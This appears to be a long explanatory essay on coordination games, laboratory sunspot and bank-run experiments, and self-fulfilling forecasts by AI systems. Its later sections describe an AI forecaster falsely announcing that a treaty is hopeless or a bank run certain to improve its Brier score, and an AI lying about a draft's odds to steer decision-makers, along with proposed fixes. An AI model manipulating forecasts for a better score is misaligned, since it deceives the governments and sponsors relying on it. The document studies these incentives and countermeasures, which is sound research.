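The restraint game has two equilibria partly because both states know its payoffs exactly. If each state has a slightly different estimate of the payoffs, there may be only one equilibrium. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, study "global games", in which the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games and each player observes them with some error. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, rational players must play the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

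To see why, suppose that the harm *d* could lie anywhere in a wide range, and that each government has a private estimate of it with a small error. A government whose estimate is above 2 restrains whatever it expects its rival to do. A government whose estimate is just below 2 knows that its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so it sees about a one-half chance that the rival's estimate is above 2 and the rival will restrain. It restrains too, because the chance it needs, (2 − *d*)/3, is close to zero. This lowers the point above which governments restrain, and the same argument then applies to a government just below the new point.

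The argument stops at *d* = 0.5, where a government needs a chance of restraint of exactly one half. It also works from the other end, starting with governments whose estimates are below −1, which race whatever they expect. A government with an estimate just above −1 therefore races too, and the threshold below which governments race rises until it reaches 0.5. A government at that threshold considers restraint and racing equally likely, and these are the odds used to test for risk dominance.

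In the original restraint game, *d* is 0, so both governments race, even if their estimates are almost perfect and each is sure that mutual restraint would be better for both. A government that reasoned this way would not believe an AI that predicted restraint but published nothing about *d*.

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applies the same idea to speculators deciding whether to sell a currency when the government has promised to hold its exchange rate. When the economy is neither very weak nor very strong, the government can keep its promise if few speculators sell, but not if all of them do. If they all know the state of the economy exactly, either outcome is an equilibrium, which makes it hard to explain why an attack happens when it does. For example, European exchange rates had been vulnerable for at least two years before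 the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. If each speculator instead observes the economy with a small private error, there is one critical level of economic strength, and the currency falls whenever the economy is at or below it.

Small errors matter so much because they prevent common knowledge. Suppose that the currency is doomed if the strength of the economy is below 0.2, and that each speculator's estimate is within 0.01 of the truth. A speculator with an estimate of 0.21 knows that the currency is not doomed. She needs an estimate of 0.23 to know that everyone knows this, and 0.25 to know that everyone knows that everyone knows it. Even with an estimate of 0.5, she can be sure of only fifteen such levels.

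Morris and Shin therefore recommended prominent public announcements. They thought the $40 billion rescue package that the Clinton administration announced for Mexico worked more because it was so public than because of its size, but they did not test this.

Restoring common knowledge can also bring back the second equilibrium. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), set out the exact condition in a model of attacks on a regime, which can also describe a treaty. Suppose that joining costs a state *c*, that a successful treaty is worth 1 to each member, and that the treaty succeeds if the share of states that join is greater than its difficulty *θ*. Each state has a private estimate of *θ* with a standard error of *σₓ*, and all of them see a public estimate with a standard error of *σ_z*. There is always a single equilibrium if and only if

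*σₓ* ≤ *σ_z*² √(2π).

The table shows the largest private error that satisfies this condition.

| Error in the public estimate | Largest private error with only one equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 |

If governments' own estimates had an error of 0.15, there would be a single equilibrium when the AI's error was 0.4, but there could be more than one when it was 0.2. When private estimates are very accurate and no public estimate is comparably good, the treaty succeeds only if *θ* is less than 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.5, a treaty that needs 60 per cent of the states would fail, even though its success would benefit every member.

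By publishing an accurate estimate of how hard the treaty is to achieve, a very good public forecaster may thus make both success and failure possible equilibria, and its forecast of membership then determines which one happens. Whether this is an improvement depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the restraint game, private estimates alone lead to racing when *d* is 0, and an accurate public estimate makes restraint possible, but when *d* is 1 they lead to restraint, and an equally accurate public estimate makes racing possible again.

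Angeletos and Werning mainly argue that public information usually comes from private information. In their simplest example, several people chosen at random announce their private estimates on a talk show. An AI that averaged the estimates of ten governments would have the same effect. If each government's error were 0.2 and the errors were independent, the AI's error would be about 0.063, and a single equilibrium would be guaranteed only if private errors were 0.01 or smaller. Better analysts would not help restore a single equilibrium. If every government halved its error to 0.1, the AI's error would halve too, and private errors would then have to be 0.0025 or smaller. In their models, better private information also fails to restore a single equilibrium when people learn from a market price or from public signs of what others are doing.

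They caution that this depends on how the private information is combined. If the AI's own methods always added an error of at least 0.1, governments with private errors under 0.025 would again have a single equilibrium. When many governments are involved, it is also harder to say which equilibrium that would be. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions, but finds that the equilibrium may depend on exactly how the errors are distributed.

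Actual players may not behave as these theorems require. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) notes that laboratory subjects with public information settled on a single threshold for attacking a currency, although theory allows several. He also simulated each version of the game 1,000 times with trading algorithms that learn by trial and error. Public information made the algorithms' thresholds less predictable, and the algorithms sometimes coordinated on news that had nothing to do with the economy. They were much simpler than a government reading a forecast, but their behaviour suggests that players can come to rely on a public signal without understanding why it works.

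### Outcomes that no forecast can sustain

A forecaster can choose only among equilibria, however much the parties trust it. We can see this by raising the payoff for racing against a restrained rival from 3 to 5 and leaving the rest of the restraint game unchanged.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Suppose the AI announces that both states will restrain. If State A believes that State B will restrain, it can get 4 by restraining or 5 by racing, so it races. State B reasons in the same way, so both race and the forecast is wrong. In the original game, greater confidence in the forecast made restraint more attractive, but here a state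 gains 1 by racing even if it is certain that its rival will restrain.

If racing against a restrained rival pays *t*, a state should restrain when the chance that its rival will restrain is above 2/(6 − *t*). That threshold is about 67 per cent when *t* is 3, 80 per cent when it is 3.5 and about 95 per cent when it is 3.9. A trusted forecaster could still supply this confidence. Once *t* is above 4, no amount of confidence is enough, and a forecast cannot help until something else, such as penalties for racing, changes the payoffs.

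An adviser who speaks to each party privately can achieve some outcomes that a public forecaster cannot, as Robert Aumann showed in 1974. Suppose two states in a crisis can each yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 6. If one stands firm while the other yields, the firm state gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both stand firm, each gets 0. An AI could pick one of three outcomes at random with equal probability (both yield, only State A yields, or only State B yields) and tell each state only its own move. A state told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have received either instruction. Yielding therefore gives it 4 on average and standing firm 3.5, so it yields. A state told to stand firm knows that the other will yield, so it stands firm. Each state gets 5 on average, whereas no public announcement could give both more than about 4.67. The scheme works only because a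 state told to yield does not know what the AI told the other. If the AI announced publicly that both would yield, each would stand firm. Even private advice cannot produce restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, because a state told to show restraint would still do better by racing.

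## Whether people follow public forecasts: the experimental and market evidence

Economists have used games played for small sums of money to test whether people act on public forecasts. In most of these games, the players knew the forecasts were random. A random forecast is a useful test because, like any sunspot, it contains no information about the payoffs, so people have a reason to follow it only if they expect others to. None of the forecasts in the experiments below came from an AI, and none of the players was a government.

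### Announcements worded as forecasts

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, set up a market with five buyers and five sellers, each of whom could trade two units. If the market price reached 150, units became worth more to the buyers and cost the sellers more. Below 150, values and costs were both lower. A high price and a low price were therefore both equilibria, and traders differed in which one earned them more. Before each trading period, the experimenters tossed a coin in public and announced that the forecast was either high or low.

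The price matched the forecast every time when traders submitted sealed bids and offers all at once, but only some of the time when they could watch each other's bids and offers as they came in. Duffy and Fisher argued that traders who preferred the other price could see the market forming and try to push it their way. An arms race is more like the market with visible bids, because it lasts for years and each government can see some of what the other is doing.

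The announcement's wording also mattered. When the experimenters replaced "high" and "low" with "sunshine" and "rain", the sealed-bid traders stopped coordinating on the announcement, although a coin toss still chose the word and everyone still heard it. The traders needed to know which price each word stood for, just as governments would need to agree beforehand on what counts as restraint.

In Duffy and Fisher's market, neither equilibrium was better for everyone. A bank run is closer to the treaty in this respect. Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, gave ten people one unit of money each in an imaginary bank and asked them all to choose at the same time whether to withdraw it or wait. Waiting paid more if enough others waited. If too many withdrew, the bank ran out of money and those who waited got nothing. The table gives the payoffs for the version in which waiting paid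 more only if more than seven of the ten waited.

| Number who withdraw | Payoff for waiting | Payoff for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | – |
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 10 | – | 1.00 |

Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria, and the first pays each person twice as much.

Before each round, all ten people saw the same message, either "The forecast is that e* or more people will choose to withdraw" or the same sentence with "less" in place of "more". *e\** was the number of withdrawals at which the two choices paid the same, which was three in this version. The instructions explained that the messages were random, that they could be right or wrong, and that the experimenters knew no better than the players what would happen. The players did six practice rounds, in which Arifovic and Jiang fixed the number of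 withdrawals so that every forecast came true, and then fifty rounds for money. The forecasts therefore had a perfect record when the paid rounds began, although everyone knew that this was no evidence that later forecasts would be right.

Arifovic and Jiang ran the game with 18 groups, six for each of three versions. Waiting earned at least as much as withdrawing only if enough people waited, and the share required differed across the versions.

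| Share who must wait | Groups | Choices that matched a forecast of few withdrawals | Choices that matched a forecast of many withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All 6 | 98% | 3% |
| 70% | 4 that kept following | 79–96% | 78–85% |
| 70% | 2 that stopped | 29–40% | 85–88% |
| 90% | All 6 | 19% | 89% |

The groups in the first row waited whatever the forecast was, as the 3 per cent shows, so the 98 per cent beside it is not evidence that they followed the forecast. In the 90 per cent version, almost everybody ended up withdrawing whatever the forecast was. The forecast made a large difference only in the middle version. There, an average of about five more people out of ten withdrew after a forecast of many withdrawals than after a forecast of few, and four of the six groups switched back and forth with the forecast for all fifty rounds.

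Arifovic and Jiang had expected this. In earlier experiments with the same game but no announcements, outcomes had varied widely when the required share was 60 or 70 per cent. People in that range could not tell what others would do, so a forecast was useful to them. The restraint game has a similar threshold, since a state needs a two-thirds chance that its rival will restrain. The results also suggest a limit on the damage a bad forecast can do, because forecasts of a bank run did not cause one when waiting was only slightly risky.

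The two groups that stopped following the forecast did so after about 26 and 20 rounds. In both, the forecast had earlier switched twice to few withdrawals, in rounds 12–13 and 18–22, and each time too many people withdrew for it to come true. After that, these groups kept withdrawing regardless of the forecast, so forecasts of a run came true only because the run was now permanent. A player who trusts a forecast of few withdrawals and stays in gets nothing if almost everyone else withdraws, whereas one who withdraws always gets at least 1. A forecaster that wanted to keep people's trust would therefore have to avoid announcing the better outcome until enough of them were ready to act on it, which was impossible with the random messages in this experiment.

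In Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019), *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, players ran firms that became more productive when other firms employed more people. High employment was again better for everyone, and the results again varied. Some groups coordinated on random announcements, while others appeared to settle at high or low employment.

Private information can weaken the effect of a public signal even in a simple game. In one experiment, two players each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were. Without any signal, pairs soon settled on 50. When both saw the same randomly drawn number, either 0 or 100, they both chose it. But when each also received a private signal, they did not ignore it, and they drifted back to 50. Governments would have much better reasons to use their own intelligence reports than these players had to use a private random number.

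People can also misjudge how many others are following a public forecast. In a laboratory game about currency attacks, players could pay to read an announcement that had no bearing on their payoffs. About a third of the groups came to coordinate on it, but players on average estimated about twice as many followers as there were. A government that wrongly expected its rival to follow a forecast of restraint could hold back while the rival did not.

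### Larger groups

All these experiments used groups of ten or fewer. A forecast for the hundred-state treaty would have to work on a much larger group, and the only experiment that directly compares small and large groups, *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, gave discouraging results. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and had 1,246 people play the bank-run game, some in groups of 10 and some in groups of 78 to 90.

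The required share was either 70 or 50 per cent. The forecasts either followed a fresh coin toss each round or repeated the previous forecast four times out of five. The table shows what at least 80 per cent of each group did in the last ten of the fifty paid rounds.

| Share who must wait | Forecast pattern | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Fresh coin toss | 2 followed the forecast, 3 withdrew, 1 waited | 4 withdrew |
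| 70% | Usually repeated | 4 waited, 2 withdrew | 4 withdrew |
| 50% | Usually repeated | 6 waited | 4 waited |

Only two of the 18 small groups ended up following the forecasts, and none of the 12 large ones did. One large group, of 84 people, came close. It mostly followed the first three changes of forecast, but too few people switched to waiting after the fourth, in round 39, and the group then settled on withdrawing.

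These results also weaken the earlier ones for small groups. The groups of ten in the middle row of the table had the same payoffs and pattern of forecasts as Arifovic and Jiang's middle version, but none of the six ended up following the forecasts, compared with four of six in the earlier experiment. The subjects and software were different, and six groups is a small number, but a public forecast that works in one laboratory and not in another is not a dependable tool. Four of the six groups of ten still did well, with everyone or nearly everyone waiting by the end.

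People in large groups were at first no more suspicious of the forecasts than people in small groups. When the coin-toss forecast changed for the first time, about 40 per cent of people in groups of either size changed their choice to match it. By the second change, the share had fallen to 25 per cent in small groups and 16 per cent in large ones. The early difference between the two sizes was in how people reacted to the first paid round. In the 70 per cent games, 18 per cent of people in large groups waited in that round and withdrew in the next, compared with 10 per cent in small groups.

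No standard theory of equilibrium selection predicted a difference between groups of 10 and 80 players, and Arifovic and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The first is that people may feel less able to guess what a large crowd will do. In a questionnaire, between 16 and 22 per cent of those in large groups with the higher threshold described their strategy as withdrawing first because it was safer and perhaps waiting later, while almost nobody in the small groups did. The second is that one player has more influence in a small group. If one person in ten waits, the others can see the difference, and her choice may be enough to lead them to wait too. One person in eighty cannot send such a signal, so she has less to gain by taking the risk.

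How far this applies to the treaty depends partly on its threshold. To reach 60 members, the treaty needs 40 of the 70 conditional states, or 57 per cent. Every large group in the experiment waited at 50 per cent and withdrew at 70 per cent, so the experiment does not settle whether the treaty would succeed. States should also have some advantages over the anonymous players. Governments can negotiate for months, whereas the players could not talk to each other, and a major power's decision to join would be more visible than one person's choice in a group of 80.

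The order in which states decide could also help. According to Arifovic and colleagues' review, Weber (2006) found that groups could keep a good outcome as they grew if they started small and newcomers learned the group's history. An AI that forecast success for a ten-member treaty, and later for a larger one, would need less trust from each state than one that forecast 90 members from the start.

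### Recommendations to each player

Other experiments gave players advice about their own move instead of a forecast of everyone's. This is the private scheme that Aumann proposed.

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010), Duffy and Feltovich had 192 people play Chicken, which has the same structure as a crisis in which two states can each yield or stand firm. If both yielded, each got 7 points. If only one did, that player got 3 and the other got 9. If both stood firm, neither got anything. Each person played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The experimenters told everyone how likely a computer was to draw each pair of recommendations, and said that following them was optional.

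The first three of the four sets of odds are equilibria, meaning that a player who expects the other to follow the advice does best to follow it too. The fourth is not an equilibrium. In 80 per cent of cases it has both players told to yield, and a player who is told to yield and trusts the other to follow the advice can expect 8 points from standing firm but only about 6.6 from yielding.

| Recommended outcomes | Points each if both always follow | Advice followed | Expected if players ignored it | Followed in last five rounds |
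|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield, or either one yields, equally often | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 76% |
| Exactly one yields | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 70% |
| Exactly one yields, but both stand firm a fifth of the time | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 53% |
| Both yield 80% of the time (not an equilibrium) | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 51% |

The fourth column assumes that players who ignored the advice would stand firm two-fifths of the time, which is the game's equilibrium without any signals and roughly how people played in the rounds without advice. By that standard, only the first two sets of advice had much effect. The fourth set would have earned players the most points if they had followed it, but it was not an equilibrium, and by the end their choices matched it less often than if they had ignored it. This is good evidence that even an attractive recommendation cannot sustain an outcome that each side has a reason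 to depart from.

People mostly disregarded the third set, which is more surprising because it is an equilibrium. One reason may be that it left them worse off than playing without advice. Another may be that the reward for following it was small. A player told to stand firm could expect 6 points from doing so and 5.67 from yielding, even if the other player was certain to follow the advice. In the bank-run game, by contrast, people readily acted on forecasts of the worse outcome, since withdrawing was the safe choice. A forecast of an arms race would be similar, because arming would be the safe choice.

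The second set is the closest to a public forecast, because exactly one player in each pair was told to yield, so each player could work out the other's recommendation from their own. Both players followed their advice in only 45 per cent of pairs. Those told to yield did so 78 per cent of the time, even though it gave them the smaller payoff. Those told to stand firm did so only 57 per cent of the time. Given how often their opponents yielded, standing firm would have earned them about 7.0 points on average, compared with 6.1 for yielding. Many of them seem to have underestimated how likely their opponents were to yield.

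An earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma (2007) supports the idea that people ignored recommendations partly because they doubted that others would follow them. In Duffy and Feltovich's account, Cason and Sharma gave private recommendations in another version of Chicken, and people followed them about 80 per cent of the time. When the opponent was a computer program that always obeyed, people usually followed the advice more often. Cason and Sharma concluded that players frequently reject recommendations, a conclusion Duffy and Feltovich thought too pessimistic.

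Which of them is right depends on how much compliance a situation needs. Suppose State B in the restraint game followed a forecast of restraint as often as people followed advice in these experiments.

| State B's rate of following | Value of restraining for State A | Value of racing for State A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (Cason and Sharma) | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| 73% (Duffy and Feltovich, best set) | 2.93 | 2.73 |
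| 67% (exactly one yields) | 2.69 | 2.67 |
| 54% (lowest rate) | 2.16 | 2.54 |

At 80 per cent, State A has a clear reason to show restraint, but at 67 per cent the advantage is almost gone. The rates come from a different game, so the comparison is only illustrative. A government can also lose far more than a student who takes home $15, so it may want a larger margin.

Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) found that people were less willing to follow recommendations when the payoffs were unequal. This problem does not arise in the restraint game because both states get 4 from mutual restraint, but few real arms agreements would benefit both sides equally.

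### Public signals outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, many public statements seem to have influenced how large groups of people behaved. Arifovic and Jiang collect several examples from banking and finance. On 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning the viability of the American bank IndyMac, and critics blamed him for the panic among its depositors. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Reserve announced that its system for transferring funds between banks was "fully operational", which may have helped maintain public confidence. Gade and colleagues (2013) compared politicians' statements during the European debt crisis with the interest rates on Greek, Irish and Portuguese bonds from January 2009 to October 2011. More positive words were associated with a smaller gap between those rates and Germany's, and more negative words with a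 larger one.

The effects of all these statements are hard to interpret because the statements could also have given people new information. A depositor who read Schumer's letter might have withdrawn her money because she expected others to panic, or because she thought a senator had good reason to doubt the bank. In the laboratory, the experimenter can rule out the second explanation by making the forecast random.

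Economists have tried to solve this problem by looking for crises that the state of the economy cannot explain. Calomiris and Mason (2003), as described by Arifovic and Jiang, studied bank failures in the Great Depression. The condition of individual banks and of the local, regional and national economy accounted well for the failures in three of the crises, from late 1930 to late 1931. In early 1933, however, the risk of failure rose much more than these causes could explain. Depositors' expectations of one another may have caused the rest of the rise, but so may something the data did not record. The unexplained rise also does not show which signal people followed.

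Prediction markets are closer to the kind of forecast at issue here because they produce a single public price. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko examines whether market prices served as a coordination device during the 2024 US election. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because the paper is a preprint by a single author at a commercial firm, and he had to estimate part of his index. Prices and behaviour could also have moved together because both were responding to the same campaign news.

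Clinton and Huang compared several prediction markets for the same election and found that the most visible was the least accurate. A donor who wants to back the candidate other donors will back still has a reason to watch the market they watch, even if she knows that another market would better predict the winner.

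## How a forecaster picks among forecasts that would all come true

In most of the laboratory experiments, a coin toss or another random draw decided which forecast the players saw. An AI would need some other way to choose, and its choice could decide the outcome.

Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a treaty will succeed. If it announces 5 per cent, governments give up on the treaty and its chance of success is 5 per cent. If it announces 80 per cent, they put in the effort and the chance is 80 per cent. Any other forecast would be wrong, because the true chance would end up halfway between the forecast and one of these two numbers, which is 5 if the forecast was below 30 per cent and 80 if it was 30 or higher. A forecast of 40 per cent, for example, would produce a 60 per cent chance.

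### Rewarding accuracy

The obvious instruction to give the AI is to be as accurate as possible. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If a forecaster announces *p* and the true chance is also *p*, its average score is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.0475 for the 5 per cent forecast and 0.16 for the 80 per cent forecast. Both forecasts are honest, but an AI that tried to minimise its average score would announce the 5 per cent forecast, which makes the treaty fail.

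Forecasting failure gives the AI a higher score here only because failure is the more predictable outcome. If the self-fulfilling forecasts were 20 and 95 per cent, the same AI would announce 95 per cent.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster that can't influence an event gets its best average score by announcing what it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee fails when the forecast affects the event, as it does with the treaty.

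| Forecast | True chance of success | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The forecaster gets the best score by falsely announcing that success is impossible. Its loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, plus the unpredictability of the event itself. Announcing 0 leaves a gap of 2.5 percentage points, which adds much less to the loss than the announcement removes by making failure more certain.

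Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, unless it rules some outcome out entirely. How wrong it can be depends on how strongly people respond to it. Let *α* be the most that the true chance can move, in percentage points, for each point of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, their bound on the error works out to *α*/2. In their simulations, the largest errors reached this bound for values of *α* up to 1/2. At *α* = 1/2, the forecast can be 25 percentage points from the truth.

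Such errors could matter a great deal to a treaty. Suppose that 40 per cent is the only self-fulfilling forecast and that *α* is one half. If the AI announced 40, it would be right and its average loss would be 0.24. If it announced 0, the true chance would be 20 per cent and its average loss would fall to 0.20. Governments would then hear that the treaty was hopeless, when its chance of success was half what it would have been if the AI had announced 40.

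Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reaction functions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the truth, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. The simulations used simple linear models, so this figure is only a first indication of how large the errors might be.

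A different scoring rule can reduce the problem. For yes-or-no questions, some rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by penalising a mistake near some probabilities exponentially more than the same mistake near others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even where such a rule works, it favours either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, never one in between.

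Choosing the forecast that scores best can be dangerous. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-fulfilling. Under the example's reaction function, the AI gets its best Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true chance of a run about 95 per cent.

Whether a real AI would do this depends on how its developers train it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways it could happen. An AI might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might also keep whichever of several models had the best record, which would favour a model that had moved events towards its own predictions.

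### Updating until the forecast stops changing

An AI can avoid this incentive by treating the outcome as fixed while it corrects its forecast, as it did when it repeatedly revised its forecast for the hundred-state treaty. Oesterheld and colleagues think such procedures could be safer, because they lead to self-fulfilling forecasts without rewarding the AI for preferring one to another. Prediction markets work similarly. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the equilibrium price is close to a self-fulfilling forecast if each trader is small.

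The result again depends on the starting guess. In the treaty example, an AI that starts below 30 per cent approaches 5, and one that starts above 30 approaches 80. A start at 25 leads to 15, 10 and 7.5, while a start at 35 leads to 57.5, 68.75 and about 74. The AI that starts at 35 therefore does not settle on the nearest self-fulfilling forecast, since 35 is closer to 5 than to 80.

This is also roughly what happens when developers retrain a model on new data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, explains that developers can usually find a stable model quickly by retraining repeatedly, if people's responses change smoothly. Finding the best-scoring model is much harder, because developers would have to learn how people respond to every model they might release.

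Governments usually decide on a treaty once, so the AI would have to simulate most of the rounds of forecast and response and publish only the final number. Its starting guess would probably come from past treaties. If most of those had failed, it might start at a 10 or 20 per cent chance of success and settle on 5, even though a forecast of 80 would also have come true. The forecast of 5 would be correct, although nobody would have chosen failure.

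A forecaster can have a perfect record without its forecasts being useful. Perdomo gives an example in which the true chance is one percentage point above any forecast of up to 50 per cent and one point below any higher forecast. No single number is right, but a forecaster that switches at random between 50 per cent and a number just above it is right on average. It also passes a very wide range of calibration tests, which check whether events happen about as often as forecast. Yet its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this case. A forecast of 0 per cent would make the event almost certain not to happen, and a forecast of 100 per cent would make it almost certain to happen, so either would reduce the error to 0.01.

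Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as match them. But forecasts of 0 and 100 score equally well in his example, so aiming to be informative does not determine which way to steer. If the event were the success of a treaty, the governments would care most about that direction.

### Forecasting as if nobody would read the answer

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different approach, in which the AI predicts what would happen if its answer were erased before anyone read it. Developers would sometimes erase an answer and would grade the AI only on those occasions, so it could gain nothing by influencing its readers. The AI would in effect report the baseline, which is what would happen if no forecast were announced.

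Publishing the baseline can do harm, though. Suppose that without a forecast, 25 of the 70 conditional states in the hundred-state treaty would be hopeful enough to join. With the 20 that always join, the treaty would have 45 members. Suppose also that the AI correctly answers 45 and the answer becomes public. If the conditional states use 45 as their estimate of membership, all 70 will stay out because it is below their threshold of 60. The treaty will then have 20 members instead of 45.

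Heitzig objects that a counterfactual forecast describes the wrong world. It rests on the assumption that nobody reads it, which is false because a government that asks for the forecast already knows it will read the answer. The states could bear in mind that the forecast of 45 refers to a world without a forecast, but then they would have no forecast for the world they were in, and each would again have to guess what the others would do.

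Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein have pointed out a further difficulty when there is more than one such AI. Suppose that governments read two. Each AI forecasts what would happen if its own answer were erased but governments still read the other's. If the second AI is going to say 90, the first should also say 90, because 90 states will join after reading the second's answer. The same reasoning justifies the second AI's answer, given the first's. Both could equally well say 20. Although neither AI considers its own influence, their shared forecast is still self-fulfilling, and the choice between 90 and 20 remains.

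### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks what would happen after each action it could take. If forecasts affect events only through the choice of action, the forecast for a given action doesn't change what would happen after that action. But the forecaster may still lie to influence which action the decision-maker chooses.

Hudson illustrates this with numbers from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, which could describe a treaty's sponsors choosing between two drafts. Draft A has a 50 per cent chance of ratification and Draft B has a 25 per cent chance. The sponsors will choose whichever draft the AI rates as more likely to be ratified. They score the AI by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better. If the AI is honest, they choose Draft A and the AI's expected score is −0.69. If it claims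 that Draft A has only a 20 per cent chance, they choose Draft B, and the AI's expected score improves to −0.56 because Draft B's failure is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can remove this incentive to lie if the rule treats all outcomes alike.

Hudson proposes getting forecasts from two AIs and giving each its own score minus the other's. For each draft, the sponsors believe the more favourable forecast. If one AI dishonestly forecasts 20 per cent for Draft A and the other honestly forecasts 50, the sponsors still choose Draft A, and the dishonest AI's expected score is 0.22 lower than the other's. An AI also gains nothing by steering the sponsors to a more predictable draft, because the other AI's score would rise too. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the sponsors choose the draft they would choose if they knew the true chances.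 No other type of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this.

The proof assumes that both AIs know the same facts. Hudson also tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions, designed so that ordinary training would reward AIs for influencing the decision. AIs trained that way became better at predicting what the chosen action would lead to but worse at predicting the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With joint scoring, both the AIs' accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In a second test, joint scoring also reduced manipulation by AIs that had already learned it.

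Joint scoring could help sponsors choose a draft, provided they describe their options in enough detail. If "Draft A" covered several ways of campaigning for it, an AI could still influence which one the sponsors used. But joint scoring does not select between the hundred-state treaty's two equilibria, because no single decision-maker picks the outcome. The forecast influences 100 separate decisions, and conditioning it on all of them would reduce it to the tautology that 90 states will join if 90 states join. Two AIs that made the same correct forecast would each score zero, whether they announced 20 or 90.

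### Answering with a set of values

Heitzig accepts that a forecast will influence its readers and tries to remove the AI's choice among forecasts. His AI gives a set of values instead of a single number, and a rule fixed in advance determines the set.

It is too weak to require only that whatever happens after the AI announces a set be in that set. For the hundred-state treaty, the set containing only 20 and the set containing only 90 both meet this requirement. Neither contains a smaller set that meets it, so the AI would still have to choose between them. The answer "between 0 and 100" also always meets the requirement, but it is uninformative.

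Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader who sees a set may decide that only part of it is plausible and act on that part, or may ignore the answer altogether. Let *f*(*C*′) be what happens if readers act on a set *C*′, and let *f*(∅) be the baseline, where ∅ is the empty set and stands for no answer. For any announced set *C*, Heitzig defines an operator, a rule that turns one set into another:

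*F*(*C*) = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

*F*(*C*) is the set of everything that could happen if readers acted on part, all or none of *C*. The answer *C* is consistent in his strong sense if *F*(*C*) = *C*. Every way of reading the answer then leads to a value in *C*, and *C* contains no other values.

Adding values to *C* can only add ways of reading it, so *F*(*C*) never loses a value when *C* gains one. By Tarski's theorem, some set therefore satisfies the equation, and one such set is contained in all the others. Heitzig proposes that the AI report this smallest set, called the least fixed point.

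The AI can often find the least fixed point by starting from the empty set and applying *F* repeatedly. If the baseline in the hundred-state treaty is 20 members, the first step gives the set {20}. At the second step, readers produce 20 members whether they ignore the answer or accept it, so the set doesn't change. The least fixed point is therefore {20}, and the AI forecasts the small treaty.

With a baseline of 45, the first step gives {45}. A forecast of 45 would produce 20 members, so the second step adds 20. The possible readings are now 20, 45, both or neither. If states stay out when every value they see is below 60, none of these readings produces a new value, so the answer is {20, 45}. The table shows the results as ranges, assuming also that the conditional states join when every value is 60 or more.

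| Baseline | Answer | States that then join |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 | 20 to 45 | 20 |
| 65 | 65 to 90 | 90 |

In each case the range runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated updating would reach from there. Heitzig proves that the range always has these endpoints when the reaction function is continuous and never decreases, provided that the reaction to an announced range always lies within the span of reactions to the individual values in it. The construction works for membership numbers as well as probabilities, and it does not require the reaction function to increase. In the free-rider version of the treaty, where no single-number forecast can come true, "20 to 90" is a correct forecast.

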